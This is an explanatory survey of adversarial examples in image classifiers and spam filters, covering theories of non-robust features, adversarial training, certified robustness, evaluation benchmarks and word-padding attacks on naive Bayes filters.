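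Tanay and Griffin proved that tilting a linear boundary in this way can make adversarial examples arbitrarily strong without any loss of accuracy. Strong regularisation, which discourages large weights, reduces the tilt. In the extreme, the classifier picks the category whose average is nearest to the input. With weak regularisation, the boundary tilts to fit chance patterns in the training data. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjecture that training on adversarial examples also removes the tilt. Fooling the network would then require moving a picture toward real examples of another category instead of away from all real pictures.

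Tilting cannot explain all adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues cite Stutz and colleagues, who found them among realistic pictures too. And if each network's boundary tilted to fit chance features of its own training set, networks trained on different pictures should make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Shared mistakes would make more sense if the directions in which pictures vary little carried real information about the category.

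### Useful patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they do. In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

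E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. It helps to classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class with a small change to the picture. Ordinary training rewards only correct classification, so a network learns both robust and non-robust useful features.

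To test this, the group trained networks on pictures whose labels look wrong. They took a picture of, for example, a dog, chose a category at random, such as "cat", and altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". To a person, the labels in the resulting training set look random. Yet a new network trained only on this set classified 63.3 per cent of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent for training on the original pictures and 10 per cent for guessing.

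In a stricter version, the group gave each category a fixed wrong label, such as "frog" for every dog. The visible signs of a dog then predicted "frog" throughout the training set, so a network that relied on them would get every ordinary dog wrong. The new network still classified 43.7 per cent of the ordinary test pictures correctly. On larger ImageNet photographs, the earlier version gave 87.9 per cent and the stricter one 64.4 per cent. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify unaltered pictures.

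A further test supports the idea that adversarial examples transfer because networks share fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the stricter set. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from that set.

### Objections to the experiment

The online journal Distill invited comments on the paper, and Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) summarise them in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first but reproduced the main result. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, later obtained 62.0 per cent with random labels and 33.4 per cent with fixed replacements, so the dispute is about what the result means.

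Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that altering a picture toward "cat" adds a faint trace of ordinary, visible cat features. People would not notice the trace, but a network could learn from it when the labels are otherwise random. Goh estimated that this leakage explained at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 per cent accuracy. Leakage poorly explains the stricter version of the experiment, where the much stronger visible features all point to the wrong label, and Goh found no evidence of it there.

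Another commentator, Eric Wallace, trained a new network on mistakes an earlier network had made without being attacked, and the new network also learned to classify normal pictures. It may just have been copying the old network through its labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had this kind of copying in mind. If a network labels a horse on a green background "frog", a second network trained on that mistake can learn to associate green with frogs. This helps it classify normal pictures only because green does go with frogs in the data.

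The most important qualification comes from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), in which Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. A new network trained on these examples learned nothing useful. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, accuracy on ordinary pictures was 11.3 per cent with random labels and 7.8 per cent with fixed replacements, roughly the same as guessing. These examples exploit quirks of a single network, not patterns in the data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist but claim that repairing them would not be enough, because the fragile patterns would remain.

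Crawford and colleagues estimated how common bugs are by attacking one network and measuring how much each altered picture changed the combined output of four others, which differed only in their random starting weights. If the output hardly changed, they counted the picture as a bug. By their loosest criterion, bugs made up 64.3 per cent of successful attacks limited to 1 brightness step, 14.5 per cent at 5 steps and 0.2 per cent at 8 steps. A training method that smooths the loss reduced the first figure to 27.8 per cent, but the change needed to manipulate the shared patterns stayed as small as before. Both sides of the debate were partly right, though fragile patterns seem to matter far more at the usual test limit of 8 steps. The estimate depends on the assumption that whatever fools all five networks is a pattern in the data, but networks of the same design might share a flaw for some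 other reason.

It is also uncertain how much of the vulnerability comes from the data. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features that a robust network uses, and ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained this way had a robust accuracy of 42.2 per cent with a budget of 3 steps, but only 2.0 per cent with a budget of 8. A network trained on adversarial examples reached 61.6 per cent with a budget of 8.

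Other researchers question how meaningful the fragile patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that they were of little use to networks that learn from pictures without labels, while robust features worked nearly as well as the original pictures. By contrast, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) argues that many fragile patterns are closely tied to meaningful ones and are less strange than they look.

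Networks may be fragile because of the way they store features. They can represent more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons, which is called superposition. For example, two neurons can hold three features as directions 120 degrees apart, but strengthening one feature by 1 then weakens each of the others by 0.5. An attacker could suppress the features of a dog by slightly strengthening many unrelated ones, which would explain why the added pattern looks like noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) raises the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that it complements the other explanations.

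### How much of the space a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. Instead of starting from a picture and looking for the boundary, they study the whole region of inputs that a network assigns to a category with more than 90 per cent confidence. To sample the region for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence in "cat" passes 90 per cent. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio

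(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance in one direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real pictures of a single category. A different method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real pictures. The samples looked like noise, but the network confidently classified them as cats or trucks. The gap was wider for an ImageNet network, at more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real pictures.

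A region that extends in more directions tends to come closer to other points, much as a random point in a room is usually closer to a sheet stretched across it than to a wire. Salvatore and colleagues calculated this for a simplified region, an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid includes the term (D − d)/6, which shrinks as d grows. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in all of them. If the "cat" region of a real network behaves similarly, almost any picture of a dog will be close to an image that the network classifies as "cat".

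The group tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. As they had predicted, the more robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions that lay farther from random starting points. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the ratio of 10 for real pictures. In a few cases the samples began to look right to people. One network with a robust accuracy of 71 per cent produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, in categories with ratios between 80 and 140.

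The correlation is clear, but a high participation ratio may be partly a result of the short distance rather than its cause. Every sample starts as noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and it keeps nearly all of that variation if a small change is enough for the network to classify it as a cat. The 90 per cent cut-off also treats the networks unequally, because that level of confidence is normal for an ordinary network but unusually high for a robust one. The study still adds to the theory of fragile patterns by showing that robust networks, besides ignoring certain patterns, assign a much narrower range of inputs to each category.

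### What makes the machine's label wrong

If fragile patterns do predict the category, a network that uses them is not obviously making a mistake. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that the patterns people notice have no special priority when the goal is accuracy on ordinary pictures. On this view, the network met the objective its designers set, but that objective was the wrong one. Ilyas and colleagues likewise call adversarial examples a fundamentally "human" phenomenon, because people decide which changes count as small.

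The usual answer is that human judgement decides which label is correct. People chose the categories and supplied the labels, so if an altered picture still looks like a dog to them, "cat" is wrong. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, formalise this by assuming a single human classification function and counting a change as an attack only if that function's output stays the same.

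Human perception is not always the standard for a correct label. Whether a mole is cancerous depends on its cells, not on how a photograph of it looks to a doctor, and a network might detect a real sign of cancer that no doctor can see. But if an attacker alters the photograph and the network changes a correct label, the new label is wrong because the mole is still the same. Using a fragile pattern is therefore a mistake only when somebody has the means and a motive to alter the pattern, or when it is likely to change by accident.

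Salvatore and colleagues object that accepting these patterns means giving up on making machine vision work like human vision. Whether that is a loss depends on what the network is for. A network that sorts photographs for people should group them as people do, but one that detects cancer should use whatever signs are reliable.

Human judgement is harder to use as the standard when people disagree. Recipients gave conflicting labels to gray mail, and parents may well differ over whether a video is too frightening for a four-year-old. In such cases, no single human classification function defines the correct label. If half of the parents would reject the original video and half would accept the altered one, nobody can show that the alteration made the classifier wrong.

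Some inputs would also lie close to the boundary of even the best possible classifier. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) considers a designer who knows exactly how likely each category is for every input. Without an attacker, the best classifier switches its answer where the two categories are equally likely. If the designer draws a boundary there, an attacker can push nearby inputs across it from either side. If the designer leaves it out, the classifier gets most of the inputs on one side wrong even without an attack. The paper proves that, in the worst case, no classifier avoids all of these errors. This matters little for a clear picture of a dog, which would have to change a great deal before people hesitated over it. It matters more for newsletters and children's videos, where a fair share of the items may lie near any boundary a reasonable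 person would draw.

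## Training and certifying classifiers against perturbations

Ordinary training leaves a network's decision boundaries close to most pictures. The main method for pushing them back is adversarial training, which alters pictures to fool the network throughout training and teaches it to classify them correctly. This helps a great deal but does not prove that a stronger attack will fail. Other methods do prove that no change below a certain size can alter the network's answer, though they usually reduce accuracy more.

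### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training does the same for the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget. Mądry and colleagues express this as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

As before, θ is the network's weights, J is the loss, and δ is the change to a picture x with the correct label y. E is the average over the data. The attacker chooses δ to reach the inner maximum, and the designer chooses θ to reach the outer minimum, which makes the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

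For CIFAR-10, the group used a budget of 8 brightness levels. In each training step, the program takes a batch of labelled pictures and moves each one to a random point within the budget. It then holds the weights fixed and takes seven projected-gradient steps of 2 brightness levels each. The altered pictures keep their correct labels, and the program adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them, as in ordinary training. The next batch needs a new attack because updating the weights may alter which changes are worst.

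The tilted classifier of dogs and cats shows the effect of training on altered inputs. Its total is the first value plus 100 times the second, so a typical dog might be (1, 0.002), with a total of 1.2. If each value can change by up to 0.02, the worst change produces (0.98, −0.018), with a total of −0.82, and the classifier answers "cat". Ordinary training on the original dog would raise both weights, including the second, which causes the problem. Training on the altered dog raises the first weight but lowers the second, because the second value is now negative, and over many steps the boundary tilts back.

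The correction relies on Danskin's theorem, which guarantees that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst altered picture can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Most networks are not smooth, and the attack only approximates the worst case, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. In the experiments, however, the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily.

Adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against a single gradient-sign step with a large budget, it learned to handle the narrow range of changes that this attack makes, but attacks with repeated steps still fooled it. Small networks trained against the repeated-step attack sometimes gave the same answer for every picture. Both requirements add computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and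 colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation.

Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1 per cent against one gradient-sign step, 50.0 against seven projected gradient steps and 45.8 against 20. An ordinarily trained network would have classified almost none correctly.

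### Balancing two kinds of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors of an attacked classifier into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across it. The robust error is the sum of the two. If a network misclassifies 10 of 100 pictures and an attacker can flip 30 of the others, the robust error is 40 per cent.

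Reducing one part can increase the other. The group imagines inputs on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between a positive and a negative category. A classifier that follows the stripes is right about every unaltered input, but an attacker can move any input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100 per cent. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack changes its answer, so its robust error is 50 per cent. The example is extreme because moving an input into the next stripe also changes its true category. A change within the usual budget does not turn a clear picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, so the example does not rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on such pictures.

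The training method that the group derived from this split, TRADES, minimises

E[ φ(f(x)·y) + max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ].

Here f(x) is the classifier's total, y is 1 or −1, and φ is a loss that is small when the number in brackets is large and positive. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalises the classifier when an altered input x′ gets a different answer from the original, whichever answer is correct. A smaller λ gives more weight to the second term. In the striped example, a very large λ leads to the classifier that follows the stripes, and a very small one to the classifier that always answers "positive". With more than two categories, the second term instead uses the KL divergence, a standard measure, to compare the network's probabilities for the altered picture with those for the original. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff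 Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives this form.

RobustBench, a public ranking of networks trained to resist attack, lists plain adversarial training and TRADES for the same network design. Plain adversarial training gave 87.14 per cent clean accuracy and 44.04 per cent robust accuracy, while TRADES gave 84.92 and 53.08 per cent. Robust accuracy was thus 9 points higher with TRADES and clean accuracy 2.2 points lower, though the perturbation budget for TRADES was very slightly smaller.

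One explanation for the loss of clean accuracy is that fragile patterns help to classify ordinary pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues found, so a network that has to ignore them has less information to use. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports the same trade-off for these images, with slightly lower accuracy when the training budget is larger.

Part of the loss may be avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images so close to the decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation budget was enough to change their predicted class. Using weaker attacks on these images during training hardly affected the network's robustness, and a suitable attack strength improved its accuracy on clean images. Weakening the attacks on the other images severely reduced robustness. The group suspects that full-strength attacks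 on images near the boundary only make the boundary more complicated. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether to give these images more or less weight in training.

### Proving a safe distance

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee instead of a test result. To classify a picture, the program makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise in each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). If the network gives the top category with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, no change shorter than

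R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the majority answer. This is the guarantee of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99 per cent of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its average.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 99 per cent of noisy copies "dog" and the other 1 per cent "cat". Then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. R is this large because changing the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the boundary is flat. With 99 per cent of the cloud on the "dog" side, it must lie 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the cloud's centre. Moving the picture 0.5 toward this boundary reduces the "dog" share to 91 per cent, and moving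 it 1 reduces the share to 63 per cent. The share reaches 50 per cent only at 1.16. If the boundary has any other shape, the attacker needs at least as large a change.

The program can only estimate these probabilities from a sample. If it classifies all of 100 noisy copies as "dog", the designer can be 99.9 per cent sure that the true share is at least 93.3 per cent, which guarantees a radius of 0.75. With 1,000 unanimous copies the radius is 1.23, and with 100,000 it is 1.9. A large guaranteed radius therefore requires running the network thousands of times for a single picture, and the guarantee still has a small chance of being wrong.

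The radius is also smaller than it looks, because it measures straight-line distance. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture alters each by about 5 brightness steps, less than the usual test limit of 8. Spread over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it alters each value by less than one step. More noise would increase the radius if the network's confidence stayed the same. But a σ of 0.5 is already half the range from black to white, and heavier noise hides more of the picture.

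An answer that is guaranteed not to change can still be wrong. A smoothed classifier that labels a dog "cat" in 99 per cent of copies has the same radius of 1.16. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which its answer is proven to stay the same under any change within the budget. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that accuracy under attack is never lower than certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

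That range can be very narrow. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with 32.64 per cent accuracy under attack and 32.24 per cent proven accuracy, though it classified only 44.73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), says the proven figure is often far too low for networks not trained for certification. A proof also depends on correct software. *AUTO-ART*, a review of how researchers test defences (Talluri, 2026), cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

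*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends smoothing beyond noise in images to attacks that change labels in the training data.

### Why so many defences failed

Many proposed defences were neither proven to work nor tested rigorously enough. Some cleaned up the picture before classifying it, some added randomness, and others tried to detect altered pictures. Most later failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. Talluri recounts how Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single conference in 2018.

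*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) identifies gradient masking as the most common reason for mistaken claims of robustness. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. A tiny change to a pixel of 0.52 leaves the rounded value at 0.5, so the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction to follow. But the decision boundary is still as close as before, and raising a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 still changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. An attacker can get around this by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

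The same mistake has recurred with newer defences. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to remove an attacker's changes before classification. Talluri reports that the method's robustness collapsed once Kassis and colleagues calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness enough times.

AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), made it harder to pass a weak test by accident. It runs four attacks in turn:

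- a projected-gradient attack that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual loss;
- the same attack with a loss based on the gaps between the network's outputs, which rescaling the outputs does not affect;
- the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest successful change;
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

AutoAttack runs several attacks in turn, each only on the pictures where the earlier ones failed, and the tester has no settings to choose. Using several attacks matters because they succeed on different pictures. If one attack fools a network on pictures 1 to 40 of 100 and another on pictures 21 to 60, accuracy is 60 per cent against each alone but 40 per cent against both. Talluri reports that when AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was lower than previously thought in all but one case, often by more than 10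 percentage points.

RobustBench applies AutoAttack, with fixed perturbation budgets, to every network it ranks. It excludes networks that give zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard attack tests these reliably. Croce and colleagues accept that this also excludes some useful ideas, since smoothing depends on randomness. Four published defences in the CIFAR-10 ranking have clean accuracy between 89 and 94 per cent but robust accuracy between 0 and 1.35 per cent.

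A fixed test can still miss some adversarial examples, so RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy anyone has found. One network's robust accuracy was 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20 per cent when testers added adversarial examples made for the network on which it was based. Writing such attacks takes expert work, although AI agents may change that. In *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest agent as of March 2025 broke 18 of 24 simplified defences but only 9 of 51 in their original research code. Coding agents have improved greatly since then.

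### The current record and its price

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, using 300 million computer-generated pictures in addition to the standard ones. Its clean accuracy is 93.68 per cent, and its robust accuracy at 8 brightness steps is 73.71 per cent. Its natural error is 6.32 per cent and its boundary error is 19.97 per cent, so most of its failures under attack are on pictures it would otherwise classify correctly.

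*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead ranks a version of this network called MeanSparse first, with 93.6 per cent clean and 75.28 per cent robust accuracy. That robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack alone. An attack that accounts for the added MeanSparse component reduced it to 73.10 per cent, below that of the original network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the top network in the RobustBench ranking has 75.22 per cent clean and 42.66 per cent robust accuracy. The newest networks in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024.

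*VanillaBench* measures how much accuracy robust networks lose on unaltered images, known as clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones, using several baselines. The table shows the average loss in percentage points. The column for identical designs excludes networks for which Bunzel had to substitute a similar design.

| Test | Robust networks | Shortfall against the best ordinary network | Same, for the ten most robust | Shortfall against an identical design |
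|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per value | 98 | 12.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per value | 38 | 29.5 | 21.2 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per value | 30 | 17.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 |

The comparison between networks of identical design comes closest to isolating the effect of robust training, but it is not a controlled experiment. The figures for ordinary networks come from different papers and training methods, and some robust networks had extra training data. For CIFAR-100, the column includes only ten networks. The comparison with the best ordinary network is more practical because it measures how much accuracy a designer gives up by choosing robustness.

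On unaltered pictures, the robust network that holds the current record makes more than 12 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which is 99.5 per cent accurate. It makes about a fifth more mistakes than RobustBench's own ordinary network, which is 94.78 per cent accurate.

Combining networks can reduce the loss of clean accuracy that usually comes with robustness. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust and an ordinary network, has a clean accuracy of 83.08 per cent on CIFAR-100, nearly 8 points above the most robust network. Its robust accuracy is 41.80 per cent, less than 1 point below that network's. Such results show that much of the usual loss is avoidable, at least at the levels of robustness reached so far.

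### When robustness is worth its cost

A designer who chooses a robust network accepts more mistakes on unaltered inputs to reduce those caused by attacks. Whether this lowers the total depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose attackers always fool an ordinary network but fool the robust network that holds the current record 26.29 per cent of the time. The robust network then makes fewer mistakes overall than the 99.5 per cent accurate network only if attackers alter more than about 7 per cent of inputs. Compared with the 94.78 per cent accurate network, the threshold is about 1.5 per cent.

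This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they rarely are. An attacker chooses which mistake to cause and may choose a very damaging one, so robustness can be worth having even if attacks are rare. The share of attacks also depends on the defence, because people have more reason to attack a network that is easy to fool.

Bunzel compares a 2-point loss of accuracy to an acceptable insurance premium and says that a 10-point loss may make a network unusable. People who buy insurance usually pay for their own protection, but a robust network's extra mistakes can affect people who gain little from its robustness, such as an honest sender whose message goes to the spam folder. Both the mistakes and the protection may also differ between groups. A company that reports only its network's robustness hides the extra mistakes from the people they affect. Bunzel proposes that researchers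 always publish the accuracy gap between a robust network and an ordinary one, which would at least make the choice to give up accuracy for robustness visible.

### How people do on the same pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data. From the results, they predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90 per cent. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Better training methods could reduce the computation needed.

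To see whether people do better, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had got wrong. They were right about 64 per cent of the time on average, 25 points less than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified all the other pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted limit. The team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer fitted their labels. In 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the picture look like a different object.

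Changes within the budget of 8 brightness steps sometimes alter a picture's true category, although researchers chose that budget because it was supposed to leave the category unchanged. Without the 727 pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49 per cent and the human estimate to 96.46 per cent. The gap remains large, but the human estimate is rough because it comes from three researchers, assumes perfect performance on pictures they did not see, and uses changes designed to fool the network rather than them.

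A network that resists small changes may still not draw its boundaries where people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two robust ImageNet networks disagree, so that one might answer "lion" and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Each network matched an individual's choice 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched that choice 85.0 to 86.8 per cent.

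The networks' average of about 50 per cent is little evidence against them, because exactly one of the two networks had to agree with whichever answer a person chose. The experiment does show that none of the four networks was consistently closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no part in creating the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, whereas participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time, even though the pictures were unusually difficult.

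### Changes that a budget leaves out

All these figures apply only to changes within a stated norm. Croce and colleagues call resistance to such changes necessary but not sufficient. Moving a picture one pixel to the side changes values along a sharp edge between black and white by 255 brightness steps, about 32 times the usual limit, although nobody would think the picture showed anything different. Talluri cites a test of 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most effective attack, accuracy was below that of random guessing.

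Norms suit text and video even less, because a numerical limit can exclude changes that preserve the true category and allow others that alter it. A spammer can replace "free" with "at no cost" and keep the message's meaning, while adding the single word "not" can reverse it. Cropping, mirroring and speeding up a frightening video changes nearly every pixel but leaves it just as frightening. Replacing 30 seconds of a harmless ten-minute cartoon with frightening footage leaves 95 per cent of the video unchanged but makes it unsuitable for young children.

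Researchers have also defined budgets for rotations, colour changes and movements within an image generator's internal space. Each budget covers one family of changes, and an attacker can use a different family.

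## Spam filters and the senders who adapt to them

Unlike attackers in most image experiments, spammers have never had to keep their changes small. A spammer can rewrite a whole message as long as it still sells the product or persuades someone to click. The filter's owner can also respond to each trick, and the spammers can then try another.

### How words add up to a verdict

The filter that scored the prize message used weights chosen for illustration. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind in the early 2000s, calculates its weights from word counts. Suppose its owner has 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 genuine ones and, for each of four words, counts how many messages of each kind contain it.

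| Word | Spam messages | Genuine messages | Effect on the odds of spam | Weight (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 200 | 10 | × 20 | +3.0 |
| click | 300 | 60 | × 5 | +1.6 |
| Thursday | 20 | 120 | ÷ 6 | −1.8 |
| attached | 50 | 200 | ÷ 4 | −1.4 |

Spam and genuine mail are equally common here, so the odds start at 1 to 1. A message with "prize" and "click" has odds of 20 × 5, or 100 to 1, in favour of spam. If the filter flags everything at 10 to 1 or above, this message goes to the spam folder. Adding "Thursday" and "attached" divides the odds by 24, to about 4 to 1, so the filter delivers the message. Summing the weights gives the same result, since the total falls from 4.6 to 1.4, below the threshold of 2.3.

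Naive Bayes is called naive because it treats each word in a message as separate evidence, whereas a person reading a prize scam sees at once that a stray "Thursday" has nothing to do with the prize.

### A game with costs

Dalvi and colleagues treated the filter and the spammer as players in a game. In their experiment, the spammer gained 20 points for every spam message that got through and lost 1 point for every added word, so adding more than 20 words was never worthwhile. The filter gained 1 point for each correct decision and lost 1 for each missed spam message. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each genuine message it flagged, depending on the version of the game.

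The group tested this on 2,412 genuine messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the 10-point penalty, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. It missed 477 when changes counted against the spammer by the letter instead of by the word, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

The group then built a filter that accounts for the attack. For each message, it works out which spam messages a spammer could have disguised to look like this one, and adds their probability to the message's own. Suppose spammers add "Thursday" and "attached" to every message that contains "prize" and "click". If words occur independently, 6 per cent of spam (20 per cent of 30 per cent) then contains all four words, compared with about 1.4 in every 100,000 genuine messages. The odds that such a message is spam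 are therefore about 4,200 to 1, rather than 4 to 1. In tests, the new filter missed 93 spam messages when the spammer added words, 94 when added words were penalised by length, and 164 when the spammer used synonyms. It flagged one genuine message in the synonym test and none in the other two.

These results depend on the spammer behaving as expected. The new filter is designed for spammers who disguise every message they can, so it treats a message with "prize" and "click" but no padding as probably genuine. This helps honest people who write like spammers, but a spammer who knew about it could get the original advertisement through unchanged. The model also assumes that the spammer knows everything about the original filter and nothing about its replacement, a combination that Lowd and Meek criticised as unrealistic.

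### How many words it takes

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek examined how far a spammer could get with less knowledge. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled, then tested both on 10,000 later messages to other users. Both filters add up word weights, but training the maximum entropy filter adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from genuine mail. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam into the inbox.

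| What the spammer has to go on | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public collections of text | 112 words | 149 words |
| The filter's answers to about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| The filter's answers to about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

The first row gives the result for the best of four text collections, which a spammer without test messages could have chosen only by luck. The best collection against one filter was the worst against the other. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, because so much spam already contained them. But both filters also flagged 10 per cent of genuine mail, far more than most users would accept, although some of these errors arose because volunteers had mislabelled messages or disagreed about them. When Lowd and Meek reduced the rate to 5 per cent, the filters became easier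 to fool.

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than the other filter, but it was much easier to fool once the spammer could send test messages. It had given a few words very large weights, and one word supplied 63 per cent of what a typical blocked message needed to get through. Training that favoured smaller weights forced the spammer to add 60 to 100 per cent more words. Even smaller weights might have made the filter harder to fool, but less accurate on ordinary mail. Designers of robust image classifiers face a similar trade-off.

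Sending test messages also takes resources. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 of them would be worthwhile to get 10 million advertisements delivered, whereas even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A filter shared by millions of people is therefore a more attractive target, although its owner also has more mail to learn from.

### Retraining and poisoned mail

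Lowd and Meek found that only frequent retraining was an effective defence. They padded the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, added the set to the training data with extra weight, and tested the filters on 5,000 other messages. Before retraining, padding reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63 to nearly 100 per cent. After retraining, the filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had unpadded spam before the attack.

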